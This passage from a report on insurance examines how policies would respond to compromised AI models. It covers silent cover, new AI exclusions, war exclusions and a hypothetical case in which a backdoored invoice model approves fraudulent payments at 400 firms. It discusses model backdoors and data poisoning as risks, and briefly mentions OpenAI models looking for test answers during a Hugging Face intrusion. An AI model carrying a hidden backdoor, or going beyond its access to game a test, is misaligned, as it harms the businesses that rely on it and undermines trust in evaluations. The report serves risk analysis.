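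Separate events can also add up. Guy Carpenter counted five mid-sized cyber catastrophes between May 2023 and August 2024, including the CrowdStrike outage, and estimated that they could cost more than 10% of the industry's premiums if they all fell in one contract year. An insurer would bear all of these losses itself if each one stayed below the threshold at which its reinsurance starts to pay.

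### How bad the worst case could be

In July 2024 CyberCube reported modelled losses of up to 234% of annual premium at the 1-in-200-year level, or about $35 billion in a $15 billion market. Georgiou's team estimated 247% for malware that spreads by itself, 200% for a destructive software update and 92% for an attack on selected industries. The worst of these would also cost about $35 billion in the $14 billion market they assumed.

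This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because CyberCube gave a probability for its figure, while Georgiou's team gave none and deliberately chose inputs close to the worst they thought technically possible. Georgiou's team concluded that the market would survive. Asiedu and colleagues put total cyber policy limits at nearly $3 trillion, so a $35 billion loss would use little more than 1% of the cover sold.

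Modellers disagree more about smaller events than about the largest ones, according to Guy Carpenter. Even after the CrowdStrike outage, the top of CyberCube's range of loss estimates was five times the bottom of Guy Carpenter's. The modelling firm Guidewire put the economic loss at $1–3 billion, well below Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500 alone, although the two may have counted different companies.

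CyberCube judged that insurers should expect a loss like CrowdStrike's every two to six years. CyberAcuView had seen no event above $500 million from 2019 to the launch of its index in 2023, according to Insurance Insider's *Perils and CyberAcuView launch US cyber industry loss index*, though the NotPetya malware of 2017 would have qualified. Five years without such a loss have about a 40% chance if large losses come every six years, but only a 3% chance if they come every two. This rough check favors the lower frequency, although the market was smaller then.

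The 2024 percentages may also be out of date. S&P Global reports that insurers now offer more cover at lower prices, so losses from the same event would be a larger share of premiums. AI models have also since become able to find software flaws on their own, and Currat and colleagues think it is unclear whether this will help attackers or defenders more.

In CyberCube's model, good backups, prompt software updates and divided networks together reduce the 1-in-200-year loss from ransomware by 80%, but the loss from supplier outages by only 22%. None of these measures would stop a backdoor in a model that a company had downloaded. Georgiou's team left out events whose losses build up over a long time, as losses from a well-hidden backdoor probably would.

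## Policies that neither include nor exclude the risk, from cyber to AI

Estimates of cyber catastrophes mostly count losses on cyber policies, but a tampered model could also lead to claims under property, crime or liability policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning that the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes the risk, so the insurer may have to pay for it. Affirmative cover expressly includes a named risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, defined both terms for cyber attacks and computer accidents in *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017).

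### Problems with silent cover

Suppose a factory's property policy covers fire from any cause it doesn't exclude, and hackers start a fire by overheating a furnace. The insurer would probably have to pay, even though it based the premium on past fires, few of which involved hackers. The broker Aon calls this "unpriced" cyber risk, according to Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021). Aon calls the risk "unintended" when a policy doesn't address cyber as a cause of loss, and the insurer and the policyholder end up disputing the claim. Clearer wording can prevent the dispute, but an insurer that agrees to cover fires started by hackers still has to decide what to charge.

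Silent cover also makes it hard for an insurer to add up what it could owe. The PRA surveyed insurers in May 2018, and *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019), its letter to chief executives, reports the results. For property, marine, aviation and some other policies, insurers put their silent exposure anywhere between zero and the full policy limits. For an insurer with 1,000 property policies of $10 million each, that range runs from nothing to $10 billion. Some of the variation came from real differences between policies, but the PRA thought much of it came from differences in how insurers saw the risk.

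Sweeney also reports that claims departments often could not identify silent cyber claims and pass them to someone who understood them. Most insurers in the survey expected their reinsurance to pay for a large silent cyber loss, but some that had checked were less sure.

### NotPetya

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a tampered update to Ukrainian tax software and wiped computers at companies around the world. The attack is a closer precedent for a compromised model than most cyber attacks are, because the first victims had installed the software and trusted its supplier.

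Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, published in July 2019, put the economic loss from NotPetya at $10 billion and the insured loss at more than $3 billion. About 85% of the insured loss fell on property policies that did not expressly cover cyber attacks. Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, reported an earlier Verisk estimate that roughly 90% fell on policies of all kinds without express cyber cover.

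These percentages depend heavily on claims from a few companies. Two large claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss, and the drug maker Merck alone accounted for about $2 billion. WannaCry, another fast-spreading attack of 2017, caused $4 billion in economic damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. NotPetya is therefore good evidence that silent losses can be very large, but weak evidence of how often they will be.

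Claims from NotPetya also took time to spread to other kinds of insurance. Two years after the attack, shareholders sued FedEx over the damage to its subsidiary TNT Express. Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for claims against a company's leaders, can cover such a suit. Verisk put the economic impact on FedEx at about $1 billion and calculated that the insured loss from NotPetya would rise by more than 30% if insurers had to pay that full amount. Some property insurers refused to pay for NotPetya at all and went to court over their war exclusions.

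### The British response

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had started work on silent cover before NotPetya. It reviewed the industry between October 2015 and June 2016, and published its statement in July 2017, days after the attack. The PRA expected insurers to measure their silent exposure and reduce the part they had not intended. It suggested they could charge for the risk and cover it expressly, exclude it, or cap what they would pay. An insurer could still include the cover without charging for it, but its board had to confirm that someone had assessed the possible losses.

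The 2018 survey showed slow progress, so in January 2019 the PRA told insurers to draw up action plans by mid-year. Lloyd's then imposed a stricter rule on its own market. Its bulletin *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required every policy to expressly include or exclude cyber losses. The rule applied first to policies beginning on or after 1 January 2020 that covered physical damage to the policyholder's own property, including cargo, power stations and fine art. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which covers a whole group of an insurer's policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021.

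Lloyd's defined cyber risk to include accidents as well as attacks, so an insurer could not comply by addressing only attacks. Lloyd's also expected that some countries would not let insurers change their policy wording. Insurers there had to assume their policies covered cyber losses when they added up their exposure, although a local court might later decide otherwise.

American regulators issued no single rule like this. New York's Department of Financial Services warned insurers in February 2021 that many types of policy could carry silent risk, even at companies that sold little or no cyber insurance, Claims Journal reports.

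### Wordings that turn on the cause

Lloyd's left each insurer to choose between covering and excluding the risk. In November 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the market's insurers, published four model clauses, two for property and two for marine insurance. Its bulletin, *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (Davison, 2019), described them as purely illustrative and left insurers free to change them. *Cyber Clauses* (Lloyd's Market Association, 2026) lists clauses for many more kinds of policy, in four groups that range from full cover to full exclusion.

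The clauses can treat identical damage differently depending on its cause. The broker BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* explains that LMA5400, one of the property clauses, excludes losses from both malicious acts and accidental errors, but restores cover for a fire or explosion that results from an accidental error. Suppose an AI model overheats a furnace and starts a fire. The insurer would pay if the model had made an ordinary mistake, but not if the fire resulted from a planted backdoor. A multimillion-dollar claim could therefore depend on whether anyone had tampered with the model, which ordinary tests may not show.

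One marine clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Marine Cyber Endorsement*, depends on intent instead. It removes cover where someone used a computer system "as a means for inflicting harm". This exclusion would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's models were looking for test answers.

### New exclusions for AI

Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI insurance has started to follow the same course as cyber insurance, but faster. Silence about AI is also harder to resolve. With silent cyber, the main question is whether a cyber event caused the loss. With AI, as Leung and colleagues point out, the parties may also disagree about whether the AI caused the loss, was a tool someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or was only incidental.

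The best-known exclusion comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for American insurers. In January 2026 it introduced optional wording for general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to Lyons, the form defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. That definition seems to cover a language model that answers "approve" or "reject".

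W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed a much broader exclusion. It removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including use in any product or service that incorporates it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A policyholder could lose cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI was involved. McKinsey found that 88% of organisations regularly use AI (cited in Phillips, 2026, *Viewpoint*), so few businesses could be sure that the exclusion wouldn't apply to them.

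CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, and adds that more than 60 insurers filed such exclusions during 2026. These figures don't measure how often insurers use the exclusions. AIG, for example, has one on file but said it had no current plans to use it.

One specialist defended exclusions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), arguing that underwriters who cannot exclude part of a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. Another expected competition to make some insurers hesitate. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".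 Brokers have a commercial interest in cover that they can sell, but the Berkley wording supports Doyle's point.

### RAND's review of the filings

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined the policy wordings that insurers had filed with US state regulators. They reported in September 2026 that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but the largest group does neither (summarised in Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). An insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds of policy.

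Insurers that exclude AI risks include Berkley and any that have adopted the ISO wording. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had added the new AI exclusions. Insurers that cover AI risks include Munich Re, AXA XL, Coalition and specialist firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

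RAND identified the silent group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the existence of the other two. Insurers also don't have to file every policy, and RAND found no standalone AI policies among the filings, although several firms sell them. AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if companies worry about gaps in their existing policies, but its estimate is broadly consistent with RAND's.

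The CSIS and RAND reports differ on what it means for a policyholder when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI risk. CSIS writes that people generally agree that existing policies cover AI. RAND concludes more cautiously that such a policy may provide cover but makes a dispute more likely. RAND's view fits a compromised model better, because there the parties could disagree about what happened as well as about what the policy means.

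Most lawsuits and reported incidents have also concerned problems other than tampering. RAND examined 249 lawsuits about generative AI, of which 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Insurers who write new policy wordings in response to these cases may give little thought to altered weights.

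### Affirmative cover for AI

AXA XL's endorsement, introduced in late 2024, comes closest to naming the risk of a compromised model. It extends a cyber policy to cover poisoned training data, infringement of the rights to use training data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Hinton describes it as aimed at companies that develop their own AI applications. A firm that fine-tunes an invoice model on data from an outside supplier might qualify, but one that only downloads a finished model might not.

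Whether a policy pays could also depend on the attacker's method. In the invoice case, someone edited the weights of a finished model, so cover for poisoned training data might not apply, even though poisoning the data could have produced the same backdoor. A firm that discovers a backdoor may be unable to tell which method the attacker used.

Coalition's March 2024 endorsement covers computer security failures that involve AI, as well as fraudulent instructions to transfer money, including those that use deepfakes. It does not cover wrong answers from AI in general. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added express AI cover to seven of its product lines, according to CSIS.

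Coverage limits are small. CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. The Geneva Association notes that insurers typically add sublimits or conditions when they extend existing policies to AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports a warning that many new endorsements are too narrow, and that this type of insurance serves companies that build AI products but neglects those that use them. All 400 firms in the invoice case use AI products rather than build them.

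### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

The comparison by Leung and colleagues, which uses evidence up to May 2026, is the most detailed public map of this market. Its 26 products are 14 that offer AI cover, six ordinary kinds of policy (such as cyber and crime), and six actual or expected exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. If they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious answer.

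The researchers found no public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they judged 243 covered, 127 silent and 91 excluded. Because they counted public claims of cover and did not read signed contracts, they describe their figures as an upper bound and expect a study of actual policy wordings to find much less cover.

The results for three threats bear most directly on tampering:

| Threat | Covered | Silent | Excluded | No public position |
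|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 8 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Compromised foundation model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| No inventory of a model's components and origins | 0 | 2 | 0 | 24 |

Insurers publicly offer cover for data poisoning twice as often as for a compromised foundation model, although an attacker can use either to plant the same backdoor. One reason may be that data poisoning is an established term and so easier to use in marketing. The lack of publicly offered cover for missing provenance is less worrying than it looks, because a missing record is not itself a loss. But a firm without provenance records could find it hard to prove that its model had been sound, or when it stopped being sound.

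Publicly offered cover doesn't match the pattern of reported harm either. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, Leung and colleagues found none that involved gradual loss of accuracy, though seven products cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products cover it.

The researchers judged that Berkley's exclusion removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats, while the ISO wording removes it for three. The gap exists partly because they counted only threats that the ISO text directly captures. They warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

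A table by Aon and the Geneva Association, which CSIS reproduces, shows much less coverage. It sets 14 AI risks against eight ordinary kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two studies are compatible because Leung's team included 14 products designed for AI and this table included none. CSIS treats the 90 exclusions as evidence that insurers are retreating, but some must be losses that these policies didn't cover even before AI, such as patent infringement under general liability insurance.

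### The invoice case under four policies

The 400 firms in the invoice case downloaded a model that someone had already altered. The attacker never entered the firms' computers, and the firms' employees installed the model on purpose. Whether a firm can recover its money depends on what each of its policies requires.

| Policy | Unauthorised access? | Security failure? | Defective product? | Payment for the stolen money |
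|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's cyber policy | Disputable | Probably, if the definition is broad | Rarely relevant | None, or up to a sublimit |
| Firm's crime policy | Disputable | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | Possible |
| Software vendor's errors-and-omissions policy | Rarely relevant | Relevant to whether the vendor was careless | Probably | Possible, if the vendor is liable |
| General liability policy | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | Possibly | None |

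Cyber policies usually require a security incident. For example, the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's cyber cover for law firms pays for business interruption that results from a "Security Breach". If a policy defines this as unauthorized access to the firm's own systems, the insurer can argue that a backdoored model involved no such access. If the definition includes malicious code, the firm can compare the model to a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but does hidden damage. The insurer might answer that a model's weights are only numbers. The firm probably has the better argument, because a backdoor does what malicious code does, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

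ISO's standard cyber form, like the Hiscox specimen, uses the date of discovery to determine which policy applies. It also assigns all losses arising from the same facts to the policy year in which the first was discovered (PropertyCasualty360, 2021). If a firm spotted one false invoice in 2026 but learned of the backdoor behind it in 2027, its insurer could assign all the losses to the 2026 policy, which might have a lower limit.

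Even a successful cyber claim would leave most of the stolen money to crime insurance, which CSIS believes most businesses don't have.

Crime policies often cover "computer fraud", but American courts have disagreed about whether this includes false payment requests. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against the oil company Apache, which had sent payments to criminals posing as a supplier, because it considered their email only incidental to the loss. In 2018 another appeals court ruled in favour of American Tooling Center, a manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to criminals who emailed it in a supplier's name. The firms in the invoice case could argue that their losses are more directly linked to a computer than in either case, because the model itself approved the payments.

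Automation could also weaken a policyholder's claim. Some crime policies cover payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, but a model is not an employee. A firm where a clerk clicked "confirm" after the model's approval might have a better claim than one that let the model pay invoices by itself. If the policy instead requires unauthorised entry into the firm's computers, the insurer and the firm are back to arguing over whether the downloaded file counts as unauthorised entry.

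Errors-and-omissions insurance helps only if the firms have someone to sue. Developers of free models usually disclaim all warranties. But if the firms had bought invoice software from a vendor that built the altered model into it, they could claim that the software was defective and that the vendor was careless not to check where the model came from. The vendor's insurer would owe only what the vendor owed, and contracts often keep that amount low. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS. If the vendor's policy contained Berkley's exclusion, the insurer could refuse the claim without considering whether anyone had tampered with the model.

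General liability insurance is the least useful here. Stolen money is neither an injury nor property damage, so the claim would fail even without the AI exclusion. If a backdoored model in a furnace controller caused a fire that injured a visitor, the controller's manufacturer could face a claim for a defective product. The manufacturer's insurer might have to pay, unless the policy included the ISO exclusion and the model counted as generative AI.

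Specialist AI policies may avoid some of these arguments. Leung and colleagues observe that several seem to treat attacks on a model as performance failures. An insurer that covers "AI Model Error" would not need to establish who had access to what, but it would also have to pay for ordinary mistakes, which are likely to be far more common than backdoors.

Insurers already have a definition that would fit the invoice case, though they wrote it to exclude cover. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5528A Cyber and Data Total Exclusion Endorsement* (2025) defines a cyber act as an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving any computer system, whether the policyholder's or anyone else's, at any time or place. This would include altering a model on a public site before the firms downloaded it. It would also include a developer deliberately planting a backdoor in its own model, which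 is malicious even if nobody exceeded their authority. An insurer could use the same definition to cover compromised models, but it would have to limit the cover to alterations of AI models, because the definition includes nearly every other cyber attack.

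## War exclusions and attacks backed by states

Even a policy that clearly covers compromised models may not pay if the attacker worked for a government. Most commercial policies exclude war, and Lloyd's also requires standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In the invoice case, the firms' cover could therefore depend on who altered the model, and they may never find out who did.

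### Why insurers exclude war

War can cause losses to many policyholders at once, and insurers cannot reliably price it. A New Jersey court described the pricing problem in a 1992 case about Agent Orange, the herbicide US forces used in Vietnam. Premiums reflect accidents and deaths in civilian life, which are a poor guide to the dangers of a battlefield.

London insurers began excluding war from marine policies in the eighteenth century. One standard clause, NMA464, dates from 1938, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) that many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's still use that clause or a similar one.

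Insurers wrote older war exclusions with armed forces and open fighting in mind. A state can mount a cyberattack in peacetime, through hackers whose employer is unclear, and the damage can reach companies in countries outside the dispute. Many of these exclusions also use words such as "hostile", which could describe a missile strike or merely an unfriendly act.

### Merck and Mondelez

The best-known case depended on the meaning of "hostile". NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the drug maker Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion under its property insurance, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The policies covered corruption of computer data but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents.

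Merck sued in 2018. A consultant hired by the insurers had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck disputed this, but the courts never had to decide the point.

The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It observed that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything close to these facts. Insurers had known for years that states carry out cyberattacks but had left the wording almost unchanged, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

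Eight insurers appealed, with about $699 million of cover still in dispute. They conceded that "warlike" might not fit but argued that "hostile" included any government act that showed ill will. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court rejected that argument. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and the insurer must prove that one applies. The judges held that this exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a supplier of accounting software and its civilian customers, whether or not a government was behind it.

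The judges drew on older cases about how closely a loss must be connected to war. A court had applied a war exclusion when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and burned it down. But when bad navigation caused two cargo ships in a convoy to collide, another court held that war-risk insurance did not cover the loss, even though the convoy existed only because of the war.

The law firm Kennedys argued in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the trial court was wrong because it added the idea of "traditional" warfare to the exclusion and ignored the meaning of "hostile". The objection has some force, since the exclusion doesn't expressly require military action by a government, although the older cases support reading it that way. Simmons & Simmons think an English court might well reach a different conclusion. The insurers settled, so New Jersey's Supreme Court never ruled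 on the question.

The snack maker Mondelez fought a similar case against Zurich in Illinois. It claimed more than $100 million for damage from NotPetya, and Zurich relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. They settled during the trial in 2022, so the court did not rule on the exclusion.

Both disputes concerned property policies with old wordings. The appeal court also declined to define which cyberattacks a war exclusion might cover. *Merck* therefore helps the invoice firms somewhat if their policies still use the older wording, but much less if their policies explicitly exclude state cyber operations.

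### What Lloyd's required

Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5381 on 16 August 2022, while the *Merck* appeal was pending. It required standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023 to exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks, in addition to any war exclusion they already had. Simmons & Simmons list the minimum terms. The policy had to:

- exclude losses from war, if it had no separate war exclusion;
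- exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
- make clear whether it covered computers outside the state that suffered this harm;
- set out a robust basis for attribution, meaning how the parties would decide which state was responsible.

Lloyd's also required clear definitions of the key terms. It did not prescribe a particular clause, and insurers including AIG, Beazley and Zurich wrote their own.

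In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, an update from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, Turk (2024) reasons that states may attack to disrupt other states, so their attacks may be designed to cause widespread failures. Turk acknowledges that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk, and that systemic losses can have other causes.

From July 2024, the update also stopped Lloyd's insurers from selling standalone cyber policies without a compliant clause, unless Lloyd's had already granted a temporary exemption. From January 2025, it stopped them from using clauses that kept cover for cyberattacks in a conventional war when the damage fell outside the warring countries. Insurers that want to offer this cover must now grant it separately and expressly.

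### The model clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association had published four model clauses in November 2021, numbered LMA5564 to LMA5567. It revised them in January 2023, after Lloyd's issued the bulletin. Each revised clause has an A version, with a paragraph on attribution, and a B version without one. All of them exclude war and state cyber operations that form part of a war. They differ in how they treat other state operations:

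| 2023 clause | State operations outside war | Computers outside the harmed state |
|---|---|---|
| LMA5564A and B | All excluded, however small the harm | No exception |
| LMA5565A and B | Excluded if they cause major harm to a state; otherwise covered up to a sublimit, or not at all if the insurer enters no amount | No exception |
| LMA5566A and B | Excluded if they cause major harm to a state; otherwise covered | No exception |
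| LMA5567A and B | Excluded if they cause major harm to a state; otherwise covered | Still covered, unless the operation is part of a war or the immediate preparation for one |

The original clauses also dealt with retaliation between seven named states: China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. LMA5565 and LMA5566 excluded any retaliatory cyber operation between them, but LMA5567 excluded one only if at least two of them suffered major harm. The 2023 versions dropped the list of states and added an exclusion for operations in "the immediate preparation for a war".

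The 2021 clauses defined a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information, and the 2023 clauses added copying and removing it. The newer clauses therefore apply more clearly to a state that only steals copies of data. But they require the attackers to be under a state's direction or control, while the older ones also applied to people who acted on its behalf.

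Three of the four clauses depend on whether an operation has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. The clauses set no minimum for financial loss, number of people affected or duration. Simmons & Simmons ask how long the impairment must last, and whether the exclusion would still apply if a state restored its security quickly.

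Attacks on American water systems in 2026 show how high the threshold may be. *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate* (Snape, 2026) reports that they affected more than 30 community systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Water is an essential service, but several utilities switched to manual operation and officials said that drinking water remained safe. An insurer would probably struggle to argue that the attacks had a major impact on the functioning of the United States. It would also have to prove who was responsible, and investigators had not definitively attributed the attacks to Iran or anyone else.

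Under the 2021 clauses, the main evidence that a state was behind an attack is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located blames another state. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and pays nothing in the meantime. If the government takes unreasonably long or never blames a state, the insurer must prove a state's involvement with other evidence.

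The A versions of 2023 no longer give one government's view this priority, and they give the insurer no right to withhold payment while that government decides. Under them, the insurer and policyholder consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official statement. The B versions leave attribution to the ordinary rules of proof, and a Lloyd's insurer that uses one must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to handle attribution, according to the association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025). The insurer has the burden of proof in every version.

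### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 war with Iran has increased interest in these clauses but has not led to a court ruling on them. Simmons & Simmons described cyber wordings in March 2026 as largely untested, and Mishcon de Reya's *Insurance issues arising from the conflict in Iran* notes that no court has tested what counts as a "state" attack. Stewarts' *War and Political Risk* (2026) discusses an English judgment of June 2025, but that case concerned aircraft stranded in Russia, not a cyber policy.

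A March 2026 attack on the medical device maker Stryker could have become a test case for war exclusions. Araullo (2026) reports in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* that Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 of Stryker's systems and did not ask for a ransom. A group's open support for a government is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the government directed a particular attack. By 11 March, S&P Global had found no public reports of large insured cyber losses from the war.

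The Lloyd's Market Association has not replaced its model clauses either. Its March 2026 list still included the 2021 and 2023 versions. *LMA mulls renaming 'cancelling' war risk cover, tightening definition of war* (Adler, 2026) reports that in June the association was leading an effort to tighten the definition of war. A tighter definition might settle some arguments about conflicts short of open war, but most versions of the invoice case involve no war.

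### Three versions of the invoice case

A state that edited a model's weights would probably have carried out a cyber operation under the 2023 clauses, because it would have manipulated information in a computer system. The 2021 definition applies only to information in a computer system "of or in another state". If a government altered a model on a developer's computers in its own country, the policyholder could argue that the alteration itself fell outside that definition. The insurer would answer that the altered model went on to affect firms abroad.

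Whoever the attacker is, a firm first has to show that its policy covers the loss. The insurer then has to prove that the exclusion applies.

Suppose a state planted the backdoor to steal money from the insured firm. The motive is realistic, since the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Under LMA5564A, the insurer could refuse the whole claim by proving only that a state was behind the fraud. Under the other clauses, the insurer would also have to prove a connection to war or major harm to a state.

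If each of the 400 firms lost $320,000, the total would be $128 million. That could hurt an insurer with many of these customers, but it would not stop a country's banks or hospitals from working. The firms would therefore probably still be covered under LMA5566A and LMA5567A, and up to any sublimit under LMA5565A.

US charges against members of Iran's Mabna Institute, made public in August 2026, describe a similar pattern. Prosecutors said that the group broke into at least 42 companies, often for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the companies spent more than $20 million on investigation and repairs. Rosanes (2026) writes in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that intrusions aimed at companies generally fall below the harm threshold.

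However, the threshold depends on the harm the whole operation does to a state, not on the policyholder's own loss. Suppose the same altered model also ran in hospitals, and the attackers used it to shut many of them down. An insurer could argue that the thefts and the shutdowns were one operation, and refuse to cover losses from false invoices at firms with no connection to health care. LMA5567A would protect firms whose computers were in other countries, but not those in the country where the hospitals closed.

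The date of the alteration matters if a war begins later. Suppose a state altered the model in 2024, went to war in 2026 and used the backdoor against its enemy in 2027. An alteration two years before the fighting would be hard to describe as "immediate preparation", so the insurer would rely on the use of the backdoor in 2027 to apply the exclusion. An analyst whom Snape quotes contrasts the fast attacks on water systems with the quieter "pre-positioning" of the hacking groups Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. A backdoored model would suit pre-positioning.

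If a state planted the backdoor and criminals later used it to commit fraud, the claim could depend on whether the attack is dated from the planting or from the fraud. The insurer would argue that the criminals could not have committed the fraud without the state's backdoor, and the firm would reply that the false invoices came from people with no connection to the state.

The 2021 clauses favour the insurer because they exclude losses that result "directly or indirectly" from a cyber operation. The 2023 clauses use those words only for war. For cyber operations they exclude losses "arising from" the operation, and a policyholder could argue that the change was meant to leave indirect losses covered. The convoy case supports this argument, since the court required more than a chain of events that began with the war. But English courts have generally applied the exclusion when an excluded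 cause and a covered cause are about equally responsible for a loss.

*Merck* involved a similar gap in time. Attackers had gained access to the Ukrainian software company's update system before 14 April 2017 and used it to put backdoors into the updates. NotPetya struck on 27 June. The judges treated it all as one attack and had no reason to decide which date mattered.

The frauds would probably not meet the harm threshold, since criminals want to make money, not cause a national emergency. But serious harm to a state's security or defence is enough to meet it, so planting the backdoor might qualify by itself if the armed forces also used the model. The insurer would still have to prove that the firm's loss arose from that operation.

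**Nobody identifies the attacker.** If the policy otherwise covers the loss, the insurer should have to pay under every clause, because it cannot prove that a state was involved. But under the 2021 clauses the firm may wait a long time, because an insurer that can reasonably infer state involvement could withhold payment while the relevant government considers the matter. It might also be unclear which government that is, because the altered file could have been on a server in one country while the firms that used it were in ten others.

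It will often be harder to prove who was behind a backdoor than it was for NotPetya. The weights may show that someone changed the model's behaviour, but they will rarely show who did it. Upload records, account details and intelligence reports would be useful evidence, but the firm and its insurer may have none of these. If the model was altered years earlier, the hosting site may have deleted its records.

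### Whether the exclusions are fair

Insurers argue that they could not survive without these exclusions. The worst cyber events that modellers considered in 2024 would already cost more than twice the market's annual premium, and a state at war could attack several important suppliers at once. This is a good argument for excluding attacks that disable a country, but a weaker one for LMA5564A, which also removes cover for state-backed theft from a single company.

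Policyholders object that the exclusions remove cover when they need it most, and make payment depend on evidence that governments hold and may keep secret. Anderson Kill's *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) criticised Lloyd's for broadening the traditional war exclusion while companies already struggled to buy adequate cyber insurance. Lloyd's had said that robust wordings would reduce disputes, but Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported that some observers expected more disputes.

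The 2023 clauses partly addressed the objection by removing the insurer's right to withhold payment until a government decides. Delay is still a problem, because a firm needs money soon after an attack but an investigation can take months. Simmons & Simmons suggest that an insurer may pay for the emergency response first and reserve its right to refuse the rest of the claim.

Large companies have a further difficulty because they often buy cover in layers from several insurers. The broker Marsh found that some clients had five or more different war exclusions in one programme, Araullo reports. One insurer might pay for a state-backed fraud while the insurer of the next layer refused. A reinsurer might likewise refuse a claim that the insurer has paid. One of the association's 2024 reinsurance clauses, LMA5630, reduces this risk by letting the reinsurer follow the insurer's exclusion if that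 exclusion meets Lloyd's requirements, according to *Model State-Backed Cyber War Exclusion Clauses for Cyber Treaty Reinsurance* (2024).

War exclusions also do little to limit the accumulation risk from a shared model. If a criminal gang had altered the invoice model without a state's help, the 400 firms could make the same claims and no war clause would apply. Some insurers deal with shared losses separately. Chubb, for example, has an endorsement for "widespread events", which lets it set different limits for incidents that affect many companies at once. To use such limits for AI models, an insurer would need to know how many of its policyholders depend on the same model.

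## Whether a shared foundation model exposes many policyholders at once

An insurer that finds the same model at 400 policyholders does not necessarily face 400 claims. A compromised model would cause a large accumulation only if four premises hold:

1. Companies rely on a small number of models.
2. A single compromise reaches most of a model's users.
3. It causes losses close together in time.
4. Those losses fall on policies that cover them.

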